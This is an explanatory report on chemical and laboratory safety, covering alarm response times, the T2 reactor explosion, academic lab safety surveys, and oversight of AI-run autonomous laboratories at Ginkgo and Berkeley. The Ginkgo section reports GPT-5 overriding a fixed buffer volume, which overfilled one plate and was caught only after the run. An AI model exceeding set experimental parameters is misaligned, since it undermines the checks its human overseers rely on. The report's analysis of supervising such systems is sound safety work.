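A person can protect a plant only if noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it take less time, in total, than the hazard needs to develop. Engineers call the time between a failure and the accident it would cause the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the response into four stages, "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act", and give a simple estimate of the time available after an alarm:

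time available ≈ (dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

The noise of T2's emergency vent was the first warning that nobody could have missed. The vent opened at 400 psi, and the reactor burst at about 5,000 psi. In the CSB's tests, the pressure rose at up to 533 psi per second. At that rate, there were about nine seconds (4,600 ÷ 533) between the vent opening and the burst, which agrees with what the investigators told the Board.

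The simple formula assumes a constant rate, so it can be badly wrong in a runaway. Someone who used the gentle rise early in the first reaction would have concluded that there was plenty of time. Akintoye and Harrow therefore check their estimates with a simulation. They also applied the method to a distillation column, and in each of the three cases they describe, the operator had too little time for a response to an alarm to count as protection. They cite an industry guideline that allows at least 20 to 30 minutes for such a response.

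In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, the safety consultant Bridges (2017) is more optimistic about people, arguing that an operator can recognise a false alarm and so avoid an unnecessary shutdown. But he says the response should take no more than half the process safety time, and the operator should have more than ten minutes to act out in the plant, or more than five in the control room. Each operator also needs written guidance and practice, perhaps a yearly drill for every such alarm.

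T2 would have failed this test. Bridges's rule requires a process safety time of more than 20 minutes for a job out in the plant, and T2's workers had ten minutes from the telephone call to the explosion. The cooling had failed an unknown number of minutes before the call, but the operator needed that time to notice. The owners spent part of the ten minutes getting back to the plant, where there were no written instructions for them to follow.

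Meeting all the conditions still gives only modest protection. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a plant to assume that an alarm and an operator's response reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten. To claim a larger reduction, the plant must manage the alarm and the response to the standard of a full safety system.

Ten minutes might have been enough to clear the site. A person can walk about half a mile in that time, which is farther than any of the nine businesses where the CSB found injured workers. Workers could have followed a rule to leave as soon as the cooling failed without diagnosing the problem or calling the owners. Such a rule could have saved the people in the plant, though not the plant itself. The engineer did tell people to move away, but he expected a fire, and a concrete control room may have seemed a reasonable place to be during one.

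### The test that T2 did not run

After the explosion, the CSB ran twelve tests on T2's recipe in commercially available equipment that loses very little heat, so a small sample behaves like the contents of a large reactor. In the first tests, which used open containers, the mixture heated up in two bursts. The investigators then sealed about 50 grams of the mixture in a container a third the size of a drinks can. Above 199 °C, the second reaction began and burst the container. To find out which ingredients were responsible, they left out the organic liquid and heated only sodium and diglyme in two more tests. One container leaked, and the other burst.

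Hall said that about six US laboratories sold this kind of testing and that the CSB had spent about $125,000 on it, including advice from leading experts. That was a lot for a company that bought its reactor second-hand because money was short. T2 might have learned enough from simpler tests, such as the screening tests HSE describes, which heat a few milligrams to find out when the materials in a reaction decompose. HSE recommends starting with published sources and calculations, but does not accept them as a substitute for testing.

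Another clue was a 1960 patent, listed by the CSB among those connected with MCMT, which suggests that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's normal temperature. Even so, the owners were probably unaware of the second reaction. Afton Chemical, the only other US producer, told the CSB that it knew all about how the material behaved. Afton's predecessor had developed MCMT in the 1950s, but the CSB found nothing published on the dangers of the reaction itself.

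Current testing can also estimate how long a person would have. The time that a reaction with no cooling takes to reach its fastest rate is approximately

t = cRT² ÷ qE

where T is the starting temperature in kelvin, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of the mixture by one degree, q is the rate at which a kilogram gives off heat at that temperature, R is the gas constant and E is the reaction's activation energy. As T rises, q rises much faster than T², so the time shrinks.

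*Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* (Sheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a step in making a pesticide. The product would take 24 hours to reach its fastest decomposition from 96 °C, eight hours from 105 °C, and one hour from 127 °C. The process normally runs below 30 °C, but if the cooling failed, the intended reaction could heat the mixture to about 109 °C, leaving the operators between one and eight hours. T2 could have used a similar estimate for its own process to check in advance whether telephoning the owners was a workable plan.

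### What the owners and their engineers had been taught

T2 had qualified people. Both owners had degrees and experience in the chemical industry, and the engineer sat on a board that advised his old university on its chemical engineering courses. The plant manager was a chemical engineer, and so were two operators hired in 2006. The CSB concluded that none of the employees understood that the reactor could explode catastrophically. Another supervisor with similar training would probably have approved the same process, and the most senior person on the site, when asked for help, knew no more about this danger than the person asking.

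Their degrees may not have covered the subject. In 2006 a research centre at Texas A&M University surveyed 180 US chemical engineering departments and found that only 11% required a course on process safety, while another 13% offered one as an option. The survey did not cover reactive hazards specifically, but the CSB looked at a sample of courses and found very little on those hazards.

An OSHA standard requires hazard analysis and management of change at plants with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals, but it did not cover the first step of T2's process. The local fire department had inspected T2 and practised for a sodium accident. It did not know that the plant made MCMT, which is very toxic, because T2 had left the chemical out of its annual reports. Like the university inspectors, the department could only prepare for the hazards it had been told about.

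The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had investigated four earlier runaways at companies that had failed to recognise the hazard. It had already made recommendations to regulators and industry, so it now tried to reach small companies through their future engineers. It asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers and the body that accredits US engineering degrees to add reactive hazards to the curriculum. In October 2011, the accreditors approved a broader requirement covering all the hazards of chemical processes. The CSB's *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including Reactive Hazard Awareness* (2012) praised the institute for exceeding the recommendation.

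The *Student Handbook for Process Safety* quotes the requirement as a single phrase, "the hazards associated with these processes", which leaves departments to decide how much to teach. The requirement applies to engineering degrees, but the owner who ran the 110 bench trials, and stopped 6 °C short of the second reaction, was a chemist.

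## What surveys and accident counts show about laboratory safety

The investigations at UCLA, Texas Tech and Hawaii found failures of supervision. Surveys give some idea of how common the same failures are in laboratories that never have a serious accident, which the investigations do not show. Nobody has collected the accident statistics needed to work out how often these failures lead to injuries.

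### The 2012 survey of scientists

In 2012 the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, which later investigated the Hawaii explosion, ran a survey with Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, a safety software company. The survey had almost 100 questions, and about 2,400 scientists responded, mostly from the United States and Britain. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* (2013) reported the early results.

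Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?* reports that 40% of respondents who had a supervisor said the supervisor did not regularly check that they were working safely. The PIs at Texas Tech were probably not unusual in this.

Supervisors who don't check for themselves rely on what people tell them, which is often incomplete. More than a quarter of the junior researchers surveyed had had an injury that they did not report to their supervisor. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) gives similar figures from other studies, ranging from 25% to 38%. A PI who never hears about injuries therefore can't tell whether none are happening or they are going unreported.

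About two-thirds of respondents said that people worked alone in their laboratory at least several times a week. Around 40% of junior researchers said it happened every day, compared with 26% of senior researchers. The juniors may have been better placed to know, since more than half of them worked over 40 hours a week at the bench, compared with a fifth of the seniors. But the figures don't compare principal investigators with their own students, so some of the gap could come from differences between laboratories.

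Seniors were also more likely than juniors to say that safety took precedence over everything else in the laboratory (36% against 12%). Many students don't seem to believe that safety comes first, even if their PIs tell them it does.

Almost two-thirds of British respondents used their organisation's approved form to assess risks before an experiment, compared with a quarter of American respondents. More than half of the Americans assessed risks "informally". British law requires written assessments, but the survey does not show whether the forms prevented accidents.

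86% of respondents believed their laboratory was a safe place to work, although just under half had been hurt in a laboratory and 30% had witnessed a "major" injury, meaning one that needed a medical professional. The contrast is less striking than it looks because most of the injuries were minor, such as cuts and needle pricks. The published figures also don't cover a fixed period, so a professor who cut a finger once in 30 years counts the same as a student who did so last month.

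The organisers emailed the survey to scientists registered on Nature's website and to research leaders, whom they encouraged to forward it. Research leaders who forwarded it may care more about safety than most, and people who have been hurt may be more likely to respond. Nobody knows how large either effect was, so the percentages are a rough guide to how common these problems are.

### Universities, government and industry

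Schröder, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Laboratory safety attitudes and practices*, compared the survey's American respondents by type of employer. Ménard and Trant report the main differences:

| | Academic | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 991 | 133 | 120 |
| Assessed risk | 18% | 36% | 43% |
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

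The small size of the industry sample does not explain the gap in risk assessment. With random sampling, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points for the industry figure and 2 for the academic one. Who chose to respond is a larger source of uncertainty. Even in industry, only 43% of the researchers surveyed reported assessing risk.

Safety training was similar in all three groups, according to Kansas State University, so a lack of training probably doesn't explain why academics wore less protective equipment. But the training often came late, and only 26% of academic researchers were trained within 30 days of starting experiments. About a quarter of researchers had no training in the specific hazard they worked with, and only 35% of academics had additional training from their principal investigator.

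Among junior academic researchers who said their principal investigator (PI) did not actively support safety, 72% reported witnessing or experiencing three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose PI actively checked that people were working safely. Junior researchers with an involved PI were also more likely to wear protective equipment. In some cases, a laboratory supervisor who monitored safety had the same effect as a PI.

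Schröder said that this relationship was "not necessarily causal". Someone who has been injured may remember the PI as less supportive, and a PI who is careless about safety may be careless about other things that cause accidents. On the other hand, PIs may check more often when the work is dangerous, which would make checking look less useful than it is.

The two percentages are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Only 30% of all respondents had witnessed a major injury, yet 36% of juniors in the better-supervised laboratories reported at least three. The comparison may have included only people who had seen a major injury. The direction of the result is plausible, but the survey doesn't establish that an attentive PI halves the number of injuries.

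*What Affects Researchers' Risk Perception in Academic Labs?* (Bechtold, 2018) reports that Schröder later said more than half of academic researchers underestimated their risk. Academic and government researchers were more likely to follow the rules on protective equipment if they thought their work was dangerous. Letting researchers decide whether to wear protection, as Texas Tech did with goggles, therefore protects people least when they underestimate the danger.

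### Ménard and Trant's criticism of the research

Ménard and Trant of the University of Windsor reviewed the research on academic laboratory safety eleven years after Sangji's death and called its state "unconscionable". They found only one study that had properly examined accidents across several institutions, covering 574 accidents at 13 institutions in Colorado between 1966 and 1984. Four-fifths of the accidents happened in teaching laboratories, and many involved techniques that chemists no longer use, such as sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth. Nobody had repeated the study, and other papers had cited it only seven times.

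Most later research asks people about their own attitudes and habits. Respondents know they are supposed to wear goggles, so some will say they do when they don't. Ménard and Trant suggest sending observers to watch, which no study had done. They also found no research on whether people with good attitudes to safety behave more safely, and none on how PIs train their researchers. A university's good score on a safety-culture survey therefore doesn't show whether its students follow safe practices, such as using the right syringe.

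In a small Canadian survey, 88% of participants said safety was a high priority in their laboratory, but 27% never assessed the risks before an experiment. Ménard and Trant think risky habits have become so normal in universities that researchers no longer notice them. That would fit the Hawaii laboratory, where people kept working after electric shocks and a small explosion. But the surveys cannot rule out the simpler explanation that most of the respondents' experiments really were low-risk.

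Their review contrasts people's feelings of safety with "objective injury data", but much of that data comes from asking the same people about their injuries. It also cites the 2012 survey and Schröder's analysis side by side, although the analysis uses responses from that survey, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

An accident rate needs a count of accidents and a measure of how much opportunity there was for them to happen. OSHA's usual formula is

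injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

where 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year.

Comparing injuries per person can be misleading when people work different hours. Suppose a university and a company each employ 100 researchers. The university's researchers each work 3,000 hours a year and have three injuries in total, while the company's each work 2,000 hours and have two. The university looks 50% more dangerous per person, but both have two injuries per 200,000 hours worked. If the company's researchers spend far more of their time on explosive or pyrophoric chemicals, they are doing the dangerous tasks more safely, but the hourly rate does not show this.

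Even the count of accidents in American research laboratories is unreliable. Ménard and Trant report that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) listed 120 accidents in academic research laboratories from 2001 onwards, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths. The list runs to July 2018, according to the CSB's *Laboratory Safety* page, so it averages about seven accidents a year. But in *Prevention of Academic Laboratory Explosions* (2013), Moure-Eraso and Mulcahy, who both worked for the CSB, counted 65 laboratory incidents with 136 injuries in less than four years after the Texas Tech explosion, or about 18 incidents a year.

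This doesn't mean that laboratories had become more dangerous. *Chemical & Engineering News* at first described the 65 as accidents at academic and government laboratories, in an article quoted by Chemjobber (2013), but the version reproduced in *Data on laboratory accidents* (Walton, 2015) adds industry. Also, only one of the two counts is limited to serious injuries.

*Analyzing academic laboratory accidents* (Merlic, 2018) reports about 110 laboratory accidents a year at UCLA alone. That is around 16 times the yearly average on the CSB's list for the whole country. Most of the UCLA accidents are much less serious than those on the list, and cuts and punctures are the largest group. Ménard and Trant say the CSB's list includes only accidents that universities had to report because of their severity. It would therefore leave out near misses such as the 30-gram batch at Texas Tech.

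UCLA's laboratories have 0.7 recordable injuries a year for every 100 researchers. At that rate, a PI with a group of ten would see one about every 14 years. Many PIs will therefore go a decade without a recordable injury whether or not they supervise well, and disasters are much rarer. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* similarly says that some institutions may never have a serious accident and so have little reason to review what they do.

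### Are academic laboratories eleven times as dangerous?

In May 2013, executives from Dow Chemical, Dow Corning and DuPont wrote to *Chemical & Engineering News* that researchers were 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. They cited OSHA statistics and called the facts "unequivocal", in a passage quoted in *A very good point by Jyllian Kemsley* (Chemjobber, 2013).

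Bruce Backus, a safety official at Washington University in St. Louis, asked the lead author, William Banholzer of Dow, how he had reached the figure. Backus (2016) explains in *Source of the OSHA statement* that Banholzer had compared the injury rate for all colleges and universities, including groundskeepers and kitchen staff, with the rate for Dow alone. Backus pointed out that, by the same method, the laboratories at DuPont and Corning would be three to five times as dangerous as an "industrial lab".

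Kemsley had also checked the figure with Dow and with the people who wrote the letter. In a message that Schroeder (2016) quoted in the same email discussion, she reported that Dow's research laboratories had about the same injury rate as the company as a whole. So the industrial half of the comparison was reasonable for Dow, though not for industry in general. The academic half had little to do with laboratories. At Backus's university, laboratories had a much lower injury rate than the campus as a whole, and at UCLA they account for only 8% of reported accidents.

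Banholzer was not convinced. He objected, fairly, that most universities leave students out of their injury figures. Robin Izzo, Princeton's safety director, confirmed that some include graduate students who receive a stipend and others do not. She added that several universities had found their own injury rates close to or even below those of Dow and DuPont, companies known for safety. But that comparison is unreliable if those universities also left out students.

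An older version of the claim came from James Kaufman of the Laboratory Safety Institute, who had surveyed a few chemistry departments in the 1980s. A 1995 handbook, probably relying on Kaufman, said academic laboratories had 10 to 50 times the accident rate of industrial ones. In 2003 he put the ratio at 10 to 100 times and said this was an estimate, not based on a single data set. By 2009 the online magazine Slate had attributed a figure of "hundreds of times" to him.

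The 2013 figure kept circulating too. In August 2016, a safety specialist who wanted to cite it asked the email list for the original source, because every article she found cited only another article. Within a week the magazine had added a note to the letter. *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* (Chemjobber, 2016) reproduces the note, which said that the statistic was inaccurate and that no national injury statistics existed for research laboratories.

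Ashbrook (2015), in *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference*, found that only 4 of 18 US laboratory deaths on a memorial list covering ten years were at universities, and noted that one could conclude from this that academic laboratories were safer. That conclusion depends, however, on how many people work in each kind of laboratory, and the list may be incomplete. Even so, its four university deaths are more than the three that the CSB counted over a longer period, perhaps because the Board deals only with chemical accidents.

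The figure of eleven is too unreliable to use. Academic laboratories may still be more dangerous than industrial ones. Schröder's results on risk assessment and protective equipment give some reason to think so, but they don't show how many more people get hurt.

### What is known about interventions

Universities have tried many ways to make laboratories safer, but few have measured whether those efforts worked. Ménard and Trant found that studies rarely had a control group and often tested several changes at once. The people who designed a programme usually evaluated it too. One study found that students' knowledge of safety and attitudes towards it improved, but their behaviour did not. Another had students report on their peers, and found improvements in everything it tracked except mobile phone use.

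The accident investigations support near-miss reporting more strongly than any other intervention, because several accidents followed near misses that other people could have learned from. Moure-Eraso and Mulcahy wanted Texas Tech's reporting system to teach researchers, improve the university's procedures and measure its progress. Progress is hard to measure this way, because a rise in reports may mean that the laboratories have become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report near misses. The slides also suggest indicators that don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, such as the number of unresolved inspection findings and new orders for highly hazardous chemicals. An alert about a new order could prompt someone to ask about the experiment before it starts.

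Reports can also reveal a pattern when the total number of experiments is unknown. *Analysis of injury data to improve safety and training* (2017) describes a university that looked into why its researchers were getting cut. Almost three-quarters of the injuries from glass happened when glassware broke during laboratory work, so the university told researchers to check glassware for cracks before using it. Merlic noticed a more serious pattern when a University of California student was injured after trying to fix a runaway experiment, the third such injury there in recent years. Three cases are enough to justify teaching students when to leave, even though nobody knows how many others fixed such an experiment safely.

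The best-known industry partnership began in 2012 between Dow and the University of Minnesota, where each laboratory already had a safety officer chosen from its graduate students and postdocs. Seven of these officers worked with Dow mentors to assess safety in two departments. The programme included laboratory tours with reports to principal investigators, training for the safety officers and a clean-up week. Researchers at other universities have since started their own safety teams.

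Student teams can see what happens between official inspections, and people may find it easier to admit a mistake to a colleague than to a PI. But students still depend on their PIs for their degrees, and a team that can only advise has no more authority to stop work than Texas Tech's safety office had. Members also need practice in speaking up. In one study, only 10% of students, postdocs, faculty and staff felt their training had prepared them to help others and intervene when someone was working unsafely.

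Merlic reports that laboratory accidents at UCLA fell continuously from 2011, which is some evidence that the university's reforms worked. UCLA had changed its inspections, training and protective equipment at around the same time, so the figures cannot show which change helped. There was also no comparison university, and reported accidents can fall because people report fewer of them. A clearer test would introduce one change in half of the departments a year before the other half and send observers to record what people do at the bench.

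Recent advice does not necessarily rest on better evidence. A 2025 review from Sichuan University, *Enhancing Chemical Laboratory Safety with Hazards Risks Mitigation and Strategic Actions*, recommends safety teams, reports of near misses, and laboratory directors who enforce the rules. These suggestions are sensible, but the review does not measure their effects. It also refers to an "alarming rise" in catastrophic accidents, but the three fatal accidents it names, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, happened in three different countries and are too few to show a rise.

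### The Chemical Safety Board in late 2026

The CSB is still operating in early December 2026, but its future funding is uncertain. President Trump had tried to eliminate it in five budget requests since 2017, and Congress refused each time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. In January 2026 Trump signed a bill that gave the Board $14 million for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*.

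The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* shows that the president again proposed no funding for the Board. A House bill would provide $8 million, a cut of 43%, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. A stopgap law extends current federal spending until 11 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*, so the Board should stay open until then. With a smaller budget, the Board would probably investigate fewer accidents, since it already lacked the staff to investigate the Hawaii explosion.

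Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* reports that the Board was investigating chemical disasters in West Virginia in June. On 12 November it released a video about three industrial disasters in 2019, in which workers could not safely reach the valves that would have stopped the flow of chemicals. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reports that the Board had recommended new rules on such equipment to OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency in July 2024, and that both recommendations were still open.

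## OpenAI and Ginkgo, 2026: who supervised 36,000 automated reactions

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected GPT-5, a language model, to a robotic laboratory in Boston. Over six months, GPT-5 designed about 36,000 mixtures and Ginkgo's robots made and tested them. People chose the goal, wrote the robots' instructions and prepared the ingredients, but left most decisions about individual mixtures to software.

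The fullest account is the companies' own paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues. All 52 authors were current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work, so outsiders have no independent account of what went wrong. The paper does list who did each job.

### What GPT-5 was trying to improve

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells. Researchers break open bacteria and mix the contents, called lysate, with amino acids, salts, sugars, other ingredients and DNA that encodes the protein they want. The companies chose a protein that glows green, so they could measure each mixture's brightness with an instrument to find how much protein it had made.

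GPT-5 designed the experiments one plastic plate at a time. Each plate had 384 small wells, enough for four copies of 78 mixtures plus controls. Software checked the design and turned it into commands for the robots, which dispensed the ingredients, usually incubated the plate for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in the six rounds, and more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in the whole project.

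The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that a team led by Michael Jewett had reported in 2025. It also made 27% more protein per litre. The comparison uses Jewett's published figures, not a side-by-side test. The new recipe's figures came from small tubes that people tested by hand after the robots had narrowed down the candidates. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein.

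It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) notes that the largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and Jewett's paper. Ginkgo had also just switched to better DNA and lysate.

### Who did what

Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that people from the two companies brainstormed problems, settled on this one and set the limits of the experiment. GPT-5 then worked out the details.

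| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | OpenAI and Ginkgo staff |
| Designing mixtures and interpreting results | GPT-5 |
| Writing the robots' protocols | Two Ginkgo employees |
| Writing the automatic checks | Four Ginkgo employees |
| Making DNA, lysate and stock solutions | 20 Ginkgo employees and a contractor |
| Loading and unloading the robots | Eight Ginkgo employees |
| Dispensing, incubating and measuring | Robots |
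| Monitoring the laboratory remotely | Six Ginkgo employees |

Some people did more than one of these jobs. Ginkgo said in an announcement carried by SynBioBeta that human roles were "primarily limited" to preparing reagents, overseeing the system and managing loading and unloading. That is accurate, but those tasks involve a lot of work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the need for human oversight of reagent handling and protocol improvements as a limitation.

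### What a design had to pass

Before a plate could be run, a program checked its design against rules written by Ginkgo's staff. The rules covered the plate's layout, the controls, the number of copies of each mixture, the available ingredients and the permitted volumes. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some would fail.

The team then had to choose among the designs that passed. In the first three rounds, another language model, told to act as a PI, criticised and scored them. The next two rounds used no scores. In the final round, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. Some of the best mixtures came from designs that the model acting as PI had scored poorly, and costs kept falling in the rounds without scoring. These results give no clear sign that the model's reviews helped, although it was judging scientific quality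 and might have done better or worse at spotting hazards.

People decided which new ingredients to allow, but Smith and colleagues do not describe anyone approving individual mixtures. GPT-5 suggested so many ingredients in its notebook entries that the team asked it to rank them. Staff bought the ones that were commercially available and added them to the permitted list. This was harmless with sugars and nucleotides, but some commercially available chemicals are dangerous to mix.

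### Two faulty plates

Staff found two plates with fundamental design flaws, both after the robots had run them. Each 20-microlitre reaction was supposed to include 2 microlitres of a standard buffer. On one plate, GPT-5 overrode that amount to make room for more ingredients, and the total volume went over 20 microlitres. Staff then added a rule to prevent this.

For the other plate, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The wells received glucose and ribose but none of the building blocks of nucleic acids, and they made no protein. A mistake with units also caused the near miss at Texas Tech, where a different student accidentally made 30 grams of explosive about three years before the 2010 explosion.

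OpenAI says the checks prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which robots cannot carry out. The robots could run the plate of sugars, but any biochemist who looked at it would have known it was pointless.

Smith and colleagues put the rate of flawed designs below 1%. Two flawed plates out of 480 is 0.4%, but this excludes designs the checks rejected and counts only the flaws somebody noticed. If GPT-5 had mistakenly halved one ingredient, the result might have looked like an ordinary poor recipe.

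People also had to fix problems in the laboratory. In the first round, results from copies of the same mixture sometimes varied by more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 noted this in its notebook. Staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

Incubation times also varied, with plates meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes staying in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 did not receive the actual times until the fourth round, so in earlier rounds it could have attributed the effect of a longer incubation to the recipe.

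### Six hundred hours of reading

If a person had spent one minute reviewing each of the 36,000 mixtures, it would have taken 600 hours, or about 23 hours a week for six months. One employee could just about do that, but a recipe can have more than a dozen ingredients, and few people could check them all in a minute, let alone keep doing so for months.

People cannot review every experiment at larger laboratories. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week in Salt Lake City. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 900 people working full-time.

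People therefore have to supervise rules, batches or exceptions. Rules need the least attention, but someone has to think of each one first. Ginkgo's staff apparently did not expect GPT-5 to change the amount of buffer, so they added a rule about it only after it happened.

Reviewing batches is fairly practical, since spending one minute on each of the 480 plates would take eight hours. A chemist would probably have noticed a plate with only two sugars. The overfilled plate would have been harder to spot by eye, but software can easily add up volumes.

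Checking only a sample of plates saves time but misses rare faults. If a reviewer had picked 48 of the 480 plates at random, the chance of including at least one of the two faulty ones would have been

1 − (432/480 × 431/479) ≈ 19%

In exception review, software selects the unusual designs for a person to read. If it selected 1% of the 36,000 mixtures and each took ten minutes, the review would take 60 hours. The reviewer could consider each one carefully, but would never see a dangerous mixture that the software classified as normal.

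### Why mistakes did little harm

Each reaction was smaller than half a drop of water. If every well had been full, all 580 plates would have held only about 4.5 litres. The ingredients were mostly salts, sugars, amino acids and bacterial extract, kept at about 30 °C. People had chosen the DNA, so GPT-5 could not switch to making a toxic protein. But OpenAI says the results may have implications for biosecurity, because they show that a model can improve laboratory procedures.

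People outside the automated loop did some of the more hazardous work, such as freezing lysate in liquid nitrogen and preparing a strongly alkaline tyrosine solution (pH 12).

The experiment is good evidence that simple checks can keep robots supplied with workable designs, but weak evidence about safety, because chemistry like this would rarely hurt anyone even under poor supervision. Finding a fault after the run is acceptable when the only loss is one plate, but it would have been too late in the Hawaii laboratory.

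### The same questions at Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials by heating powders in furnaces. In its first campaign, it tested 353 recipes in 17 days, according to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023).

| | OpenAI and Ginkgo | A-Lab, first campaign |
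|---|---|---|
| What people chose | One protein, to make as cheaply as possible | 57 target materials |
| What software chose | Amounts of each ingredient | Ingredients and temperature |
| Size of a sample | 20 microlitres | Several grams |
| Conditions | About 30 °C | A furnace, after mixing with ethanol |
| Who loaded the materials | People | People |

Researchers removed many hazards before the robots started by excluding radioactive elements, mercury, arsenic and groups of materials that are awkward to handle, such as sulfides. They also calculated which of the remaining materials would be stable in air at 600 to 1,100 °C. Removing a hazard is the most reliable kind of protection in the hierarchy of controls, but some hazards remained. At least one target contained nickel, whose compounds can cause cancer if inhaled, and staff load the powders by hand in bottles of 50 to 100 grams.

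The software also had an upper limit on the temperatures it could choose. One program predicted a suitable temperature from published recipes. If the first recipes failed, another program started 300 °C below that prediction and worked up to it in steps of 100 °C. Some materials needed more heat, so people reground the samples and heated them further, which produced two more of the targets. The limit was part of a search method and nobody described it as a safety measure, but it had the useful effect of leaving hotter experiments to people.

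*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs the A-Lab. The software checks that each request has valid formats and values, and it treats requests from people and AI the same way. An operator can cancel a task, but the cancel button is not an emergency stop, because a task already under way first determines how to stop without suddenly interrupting the robots.

Furnace tasks were the most likely to need a person's help. About 20 of 403 tasks in the ordinary furnaces had a problem, and 17 of those failed completely. Six of 27 tasks had a problem in the furnaces that heat samples under flowing gas. The robots that retrieved and ground the heated powder had problems in about 118 of 2,818 tasks, but only 28 failed. A task failed when the software had no way to recover, so a person had to remove the samples and reset the equipment. Failure does not mean that a furnace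 was dangerous. Fei and colleagues blame worn hardware and new communication faults, and expect fewer failures as they add recovery routines.

At night that person may be asleep. Scientific American describes the A-Lab running after midnight with nobody there. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots stop, and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. This works well for a jammed rack, which can wait until morning. But a furnace stays hot after the robots stop, so a fault there could leave the student less time to respond.

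The alerts come with instructions so that people who know little about the system can respond. This makes the work easier to share, but someone who relies on them may not recognise a problem the instructions don't cover.

By 2026 the laboratory had a second system, for materials that air or moisture would ruin. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, put the robots and furnaces in a sealed box of nitrogen and had GPT-5 choose what to make. One GPT-5 agent could change both composition and temperature. Two others could change only composition, and a formula set the temperature at three-quarters of the ingredients' average melting point. The researchers did this to keep the search focused, but it also shows that a laboratory can give an AI control of one setting but not another. People still sealed the finished samples and moved them to an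 X-ray machine outside the box. An average heating cycle took 21 hours, so having a person present throughout would require night shifts.

The A-Lab also needed people to check its conclusions. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* gives the original result, 41 new compounds from 58 targets. da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, report that the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The corrected paper reports 36 successes from 57 targets, and four others that X-ray data alone could not settle. A person watching the robots would not have caught these errors, because the robots had followed the software's instructions.

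### Autonomous laboratories in late 2026

Companies and governments are now buying these systems. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo installation at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington state, as part of the federal Genesis Mission programme. PNNL has also built an AI agent that translates a scientist's goal into robot commands, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). The drug company Novo is buying a Ginkgo laboratory for its new research site in Massachusetts, according to Chowdhry's *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*.

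Ginkgo also sells time in Nebula, its autonomous laboratory. Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced in October that it was adding a cell-imaging instrument to the laboratory. Scientists anywhere can submit an experiment, get a price and have the robots run it. In a service like this, the person who designs an experiment may never meet the people who load the chemicals, so they have fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding.

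Operators present unattended running mainly as a convenience. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, told Scientific American that scientists like running an experiment overnight and "wake up in the morning to data with my coffee". He compared laboratory automation to the self-driving cars of five years ago. But "unattended" can mean only that nobody is in the room, or also that nobody is responsible for watching. The protein experiment had six remote monitors, and the A-Lab has a student on call.

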